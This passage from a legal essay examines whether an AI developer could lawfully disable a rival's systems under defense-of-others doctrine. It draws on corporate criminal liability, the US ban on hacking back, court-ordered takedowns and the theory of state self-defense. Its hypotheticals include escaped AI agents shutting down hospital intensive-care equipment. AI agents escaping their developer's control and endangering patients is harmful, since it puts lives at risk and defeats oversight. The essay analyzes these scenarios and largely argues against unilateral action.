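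The warning test example shows how much that promise matters. After the company's own test flagged the run, the chance of catastrophe was 15.5%. If an assessor ran an independent test of the same accuracy and the run passed, the chance would fall back to 2%, the same as before either test. A company that disabled the project anyway would find it very hard to persuade a jury that a reasonable person would have done the same.

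If the assessor instead agrees with the company and puts the danger at 10%, the company has good grounds for the first of its three beliefs. But an assessor who evaluates AI systems would not normally say whether disabling this project would prevent the danger, because that depends on what other developers do next.

The third belief becomes harder to defend, because a finding that would convince a jury after the event would probably have convinced a regulator, a judge or the rival's investors before it. The company would have to show that it gave them the finding and they still failed to stop the run.

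In the ongoing-attack case there is no time to appoint an assessor, but the hospital can do much of an assessor's job. It knows whether it has hired anyone to test its security, whether any patient is in danger and whether its own staff can cut the agents off. It also has no stake in which AI developer succeeds. If the company can reach the hospital and doesn't call, it will struggle to show that its belief was reasonable. If it calls and nobody answers while the agents are shutting down equipment in intensive care, a mistake about what the agents are doing would be easy to forgive.

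## Whether a company can be the defender

The woman outside the station saw the danger, judged it and hit the attacker's arm, all within a few seconds. In the acting company, different people would take these steps. An engineer might notice the escaped agents, an analyst trace them to the rival, an executive approve the shutdown after talking to the lawyers, and a technician carry it out. Under the Model Penal Code, the defense depends on what "the actor" believed, so a court would first have to decide whose beliefs count as the company's.

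### Acts and beliefs of a company

American federal courts use a rule called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which they took from tort law. An employee's crime is also the company's if he committed it within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. A company can be convicted even if it forbade the crime. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Hilton hotel chain because a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with a boycott, although his superiors had told him not to.

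The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule for most serious crimes. Under section 2.07, a company is guilty only if its board or a high-ranking manager authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the offense.

English law traditionally looked to even more senior people. Under what *The Attribution of Culpability to Limited Companies* (2009) calls the doctrine of identification, the conduct and state of mind of certain high-ranking officials count as the company's own. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but a shopper found only full-price packets because the store's manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had a defense if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords held that the manager was another person because he ran one of hundreds of shops and was not part of the company's directing mind.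 The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the test caused difficulty in large, complex organisations.

Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes in 2026. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority, the company is guilty of it too. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. Another law firm, Willkie, lists computer misuse among the offences now covered. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, prosecutors need not show that the company authorized the act or knew about it.

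These rules can lead to different verdicts on the same facts. Suppose the executive honestly believes that the rival's agents are attacking the hospital, but the technician who shuts them down has just learned that the hospital hired the rival to test its security. He keeps quiet because he wants the rival to fail. The technician has no defense. In an American federal court, his crime is probably the company's too, since he was doing his job and meant to benefit his employer. In England, the company may well be acquitted, since the technician is not a senior manager and the executive made an honest mistake.

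Unlike a lone bystander, a company can have information that never reaches the person who needs it, even when everyone is honest. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let a jury treat the Bank of New England as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. If the hospital had emailed a salesman at the company behind the shutdown about the test, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew there was no attack, even though nobody involved in the shutdown knew this.

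### The employee's defense and the company's

The wording of the defenses does not exclude companies. The Model Penal Code's definition of "actor" includes a corporation where relevant, and Britain's Interpretation Act 1978 makes "person" include a company unless the context shows otherwise. The legal theorist Sylvia Rich writes in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?* (2018) that every defense is open to every defendant by default, but that scholars have written very little about which ones suit companies.

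In simple cases a company hardly needs a defense of its own, because if the people acting for it are justified, it should normally be safe from conviction too. If a nightclub's bouncer stops a stabbing with reasonable force, he commits no crime, so there is no crime to attribute to the club. Section 250 has the same effect, because it applies only when a senior manager "commits an offence". In Germany only human beings can be guilty of crimes, though the authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences.

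Excuses are harder to extend to a company. Rich imagines an arms company with five directors, one of whom wants to sell guns to a criminal gang. The gang kidnaps relatives of two others, and all three vote for the sale. Rich thinks the company did act out of fear, but she would still convict it because the two remaining directors, who were under no threat, should have stopped the sale, even if that meant breaking the company's voting rules. She adds that people choose to create companies and that the state gives companies privileges such as limited liability, so the law may expect more of a company than of a frightened individual.

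Rich writes about duress, but says in a footnote that her reasons for a higher standard would also apply to mistakes of fact. That seems right, because a company can ask a second team to check the first team's work, while a bystander can rely only on what she sees. Australia already has a similar rule for some offenses. According to *Division 12*, an Attorney-General's Department guide to the federal criminal code, an employee's reasonable mistake does not clear the company of a strict-liability offense unless the company also proves that it supervised the employee diligently.

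Rich would be more lenient if nobody else in the company could have intervened. In another of her examples, someone threatens everyone working in a factory at night, and they hand over explosives that he will use on an empty building. She would probably excuse the whole company, because only those workers were there to decide. Similarly, if two engineers on a night shift at the acting company saw patients in danger and had minutes to act, a court could judge the company by what those two could have known. In the planned-run case, the company has a month, so a court could expect it to draw on everyone it employs.

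The law tolerates hasty defenders because they have little time to think. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1921 that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". English courts must also take into account that a defender may not be able to judge exactly how much force she needs. A company that has commissioned a legal opinion on its plan has already had time to reflect, so it can't claim the same leniency.

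Planning does not rule out a defense, however. In 1981 an English shopkeeper made petrol bombs after rioters had damaged his shop and he feared they would return. The Court of Appeal later held that protecting himself could be a lawful purpose for having them. An AI developer could plan more carefully by deciding in advance whom to call about escaped agents, who must confirm the attack, and who may approve a response. Such a plan would make the company's belief more reasonable in an emergency, but a training run that is 30 days away would still not be an emergency.

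### The ban on hacking back

Unless it sent people to break into a building, a company would have to enter or disrupt its rival's computers without permission, which is a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Intentionally damaging someone's computers can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offense, and the owner can also sue. Stener explains in *Delegating Hacking Back* that the act bars even an organization under attack from "hacking back" by breaking into its attacker's computers. The organization has to rely on law enforcement agencies, which she describes as overburdened.

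The act exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for private rescuers. After the Oakland cannabis decision, a federal judge could easily conclude that Congress has decided who may break into computers. The company might reply that Congress was thinking of thieves and vandals, not someone saving patients in intensive care. A sympathetic judge might agree in the case of an ongoing attack, but the company couldn't rely on that.

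Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema tried to loosen the ban with the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), which would have given a defense to prosecution to people resisting intrusions into their own computers. *House Bill Would Allow “Hacking Back” in Defense of Private Networks* explains that these defenders could have gone beyond their own networks to monitor, identify and disrupt attackers. The 2019 version said that only qualified defenders who were highly confident of the attacker's identity should do so, and that they should take extreme care not to affect other people's computers or start a cycle of retaliation.

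Neither bill became law. The 2019 bill went to a House subcommittee on June 28 of that year and died there, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Stener reports that the objections concerned the difficulty of identifying attackers, the effect on foreign policy, and immunity for the companies involved.

The bill would not have helped the acting company much anyway. In the ongoing-attack case, the victim is the hospital, whose computers the company is defending. The 2017 text also excluded destroying information on another person's computer if that information did not belong to the victim. In the planned-run case, there is no intrusion to resist.

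An opinion article in The Cipher Brief criticizes Congress for not deciding, in forty years, whether a victim of data theft may interrupt the transfer while it is happening. The criticism is fair, since a shopkeeper may grab a thief's bag at the door, and it seems arbitrary that he must watch while someone copies his files. But the shopkeeper can see who is holding the bag, whereas someone who struck back quickly during the Hugging Face incident might have hit a bystander.

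### Washington recruits private hackers

The US national cyber strategy of March 6, 2026 promised incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy did not explicitly call for a law allowing companies to hack back. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) adds that a strategy document can't amend a criminal statute. The same article describes a new unit at Google whose stated purpose includes dismantling cybercriminals' infrastructure, so a leading AI developer already has staff for this kind of work.

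According to The Record, an American official named Lind told European officials that involving the private sector did not mean hacking back.

On August 12, President Trump went further and ordered a program in which private companies would carry out offensive operations for the government. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A company that discovers it has hit an American person or a computer in the United States must stop at once and report it.

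These conditions exclude an American rival. The program covers groups that conduct cybercrime, which may not include a foreign developer that has lost control of its agents, even if those agents have broken into an American hospital. Preparing a training run is not cybercrime either. Where the program does apply, the company works as the government's contractor, so in Thorburn's terms it borrows an official's power instead of claiming one for itself.

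Even these contractors may face lawsuits. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) warns that it is unclear how far the exemption for law enforcement protects a private company acting on the government's behalf, and that a government contract gives no immunity under foreign hacking laws. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, also says the program raises new questions for participants. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October the administration was still looking for people to lead the program and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

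Senator Mike Lee has proposed reviving letters of marque, the commissions that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. The United States last issued them during the War of 1812. According to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*, his bill would let the president commission hackers, who could raid foreign criminals and keep a share of what they seize. Even under the bill, hackers would need a commission, and they could not act against any American citizen or entity.

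### Getting a court order

Private companies already disrupt criminals' computer networks lawfully by going to court first. Microsoft says in *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) that it has filed around 40 such cases since 2008.

In a June 2026 case against the operators of two malicious programs, Amadey and StealC, for example, Microsoft filed a sealed complaint and obtained a temporary restraining order. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case was decided. The injunction would direct the companies that register internet addresses to transfer the operators' addresses to Microsoft or disable them, and to preserve the contents as evidence. Nobody could change the arrangement without the court's permission. Microsoft also sought a permanent injunction and damages.

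The method can work on a large scale. Microsoft seized 338 websites linked to a password-stealing service under an order from a federal court in New York (Microsoft, 2025). The method has also worked abroad. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* reports that Microsoft shut down RedVDS, a service criminals used to cheat people out of millions, with separate court orders in Florida and Britain, where a local company hosted the equipment.

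A court order does not prevent every mistake. IR Global recalls that critics blamed Microsoft for harming innocent third parties when it took down the Citadel criminal network in 2013. But if a federal judge grants a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The company requesting the order must also ordinarily deposit security to compensate anyone the court wrongly restrains.

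In the ongoing-attack case, the hospital could ask for an order against the rival or the company that hosts the agents, and the acting company could supply the evidence. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but that may still be too slow for a patient on a ventilator. The planned-run case leaves plenty of time, but the rival would appear in court and contest the 10% figure, unlike Microsoft's targets, who were running criminal services, often under false names. The company might lose, but the difficulty of winning doesn't justify bypassing the court.

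### From a person to a state to a company

International lawyers have long argued about whether a right that belongs to a person also belongs to an organization. In *Defending Humanity* (2008), George Fletcher and Jens Ohlin argue that the international law of force should follow the criminal law of defense. They rely partly on the French text of the United Nations Charter, which calls a state's right of defense "légitime défense", a phrase that in French criminal law covers defending others as well as oneself. They conclude that a state may defend others, including a national group under attack by its own government.

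If a state can intervene as a bystander, it is hard to see why a company should be disqualified for being an organization. But Fletcher and Ohlin also hold states to the limits of criminal law, which require the attack to be overt and imminent and the response to be necessary and proportionate. A company that relies on their argument to count as a defender must accept the same limits, and the planned run is not an overt attack.

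The philosopher David Rodin reaches the opposite conclusion about states in *War and Self-Defense* (2002). He questions two ways of deriving national defense from personal self-defense. The first treats a state at war as only protecting its citizens' lives. Rodin replies with a bloodless invasion, in which the invader will kill nobody unless the citizens resist. International law lets the state fight, even though its citizens' lives are not in danger until it does. The second treats the state as having a life of its own to defend, much as a person does. Rodin doubts that a state's independence or shared culture has the right kind of value, since some states oppress their people and some cultures might do better under the invader.

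His first objection does not count against the company in the ongoing-attack case. Patients' lives are in danger whether or not anyone resists, and any of the company's engineers could defend them as a private person. Two bystanders may act together to stop a stabbing, and it should make no difference that they have the same employer. But if the company's right consists only of its employees' rights, it can't permit more than theirs do. If an engineer may not wreck a rival's machines on a 10% estimate, joining a company of five thousand people does not change that.

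Rodin's second objection is much stronger against a company than against a state. A state can at least claim to protect a people's common life and to act in their name. A company represents its shareholders, and it has no common life that could give it any right to defend humanity that its engineers lack as individuals.

States also have an argument for using force that companies don't. A country under invasion has no world police to call, whereas a company can turn to its government's police and courts. Even so, Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that defends itself to report immediately to the Security Council, and the right to self-defense lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Rodin thinks military force could have the authority of law enforcement only under something like a world state. It would be strange to give a company more freedom to use force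 than the Charter gives a country.

### What the rival's guards may do

If the acting company is justified, the rival may have no right to resist it. Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, for example, an owner can't forbid someone to interfere with his property when this is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is far greater than the damage the interference would cause him. He can only claim compensation afterwards.

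This rule is reasonable when the hiker breaks into the cabin, and also in the ongoing-attack case if the agents really are endangering patients and the rival can't stop them. The rival's engineers should then not interfere with the shutdown. In Germany, those who knowingly obstructed it might commit an offence under section 323c, which protects people giving help.

Suppose the company sends technicians to shut down the rival's data centre a month before the planned run, and a guard meets them at the gate. Even the company thinks the machines are probably harmless. If the company's reasonable belief is enough to justify the shutdown, the guard must probably stand aside while the technicians wreck his employer's lawful business. If the law instead requires a real danger, his right to resist depends on how a training run that hasn't started would turn out.

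Fletcher long argued that a mistaken defender is only excused, so the innocent person he attacks keeps the right to fight back. This is fair to the guard, but the two sides still have to find out who is mistaken. Under the Model Penal Code, a guard who honestly takes the technicians for burglars may use moderate force to keep them out, even if they are justified. The code rarely allows deadly force to protect property, but a struggle could escalate until the two groups injure each other, and a court might have to acquit everyone involved.

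The code also gives the guard an odd reason not to listen to the technicians, because it allows a defense for mistakes about the facts but not about the criminal law. If they truly are justified and convince him that people will die unless they get in, he may lose his defense for stopping them.

When the company acts remotely, the rival's engineers can resist without touching anyone, by blocking the intrusion or restarting their machines. It is not normally a crime to do this on their own computers, so they need no legal defense. The company would then have to withdraw or do more damage, and it would have to justify each further step separately.

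### What the police should do

An officer called to the data centre can't decide at the gate whether a training run will endanger the world. If nobody is in immediate danger, he should stop the technicians, keep the machines as they are, and pass the company's evidence to someone who can assess it. The company loses little if it is right, because 30 days remain, and the officer prevents billions of dollars' worth of damage if it is wrong.

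The officer should also arrest the technicians if they refuse to leave, and they may not resist him by force even if a jury might later find them justified. If the law permitted their plan, the officer would have no reason to stop them, and he could lawfully help them past the guard. The police would then be helping one AI developer wreck another's work based on the first developer's own forecast. Few people would accept that, which is a strong reason to think the company has no justification in the planned-run case.

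During an attack on a hospital, the officer should ask the hospital whether patients are in danger and get the rival to shut the agents down. If the rival can't, he should not interrupt a shutdown that is saving lives merely because the people doing it have broken into a computer. But once an official can direct the response, the company should tell him what it is doing and stop if he orders it to.

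If a company shuts down a rival's systems remotely, the police may not know who is involved. The rival would report an intrusion, and investigators already tracing the escaped agents might mistake the company's work for part of the same attack. A company that wants to rescue the hospital therefore has a practical reason to call the police before it acts. If the police then forbid the shutdown and take charge themselves, the company can hardly argue that it had no alternative.

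### Stopping one attack and governing an industry

If a company stopped all its rivals' machines, the rivals would still have their engineers, money and research, and they could buy new chips. To keep them from rebuilding, the company would have to watch them, search for hidden projects, and disable each new one, possibly for decades.

The company would also have to decide which AI projects to allow. A rival might want to restart a small model that reads medical scans, or claim that its new design is safe. If the company refused every request, it would shut down the industry. If it granted some, it would become an unelected licensing authority, with rules, inspectors and penalties but no way to appeal against its decisions. Competition law has long prohibited companies from gaining a monopoly by destroying their competitors' means of doing business.

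Defense of others is meant for brief interventions, so it gives no guidance on how to exercise such power. The woman at the station had to release the attacker once it was safe, or hand him to the police. The hiker in the cabin may burn the furniture during the blizzard, but she may not move in and decide who uses the mountain. A company would likewise need a new emergency to justify each shutdown.

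The law of war makes this distinction. A state that repels an invader and occupies part of the invader's territory does not gain the right to rule that territory as it likes. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, it must restore public order and, unless absolutely prevented, respect the laws already in force. Lawyers needed these separate rules because the right to stop an attack does not determine how the defender may govern the people who made it.

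Courts sometimes give private companies lasting control over someone else's property. Microsoft, for example, may hold a criminal's internet addresses for years. But a judge gave it that control in a particular case, the defendants can contest it in court, and the judge can change the order or take the addresses away. If a company disabled all its rivals' AI projects, no judge would oversee it, and the rivals could get their projects back only by persuading the company that had disabled them.
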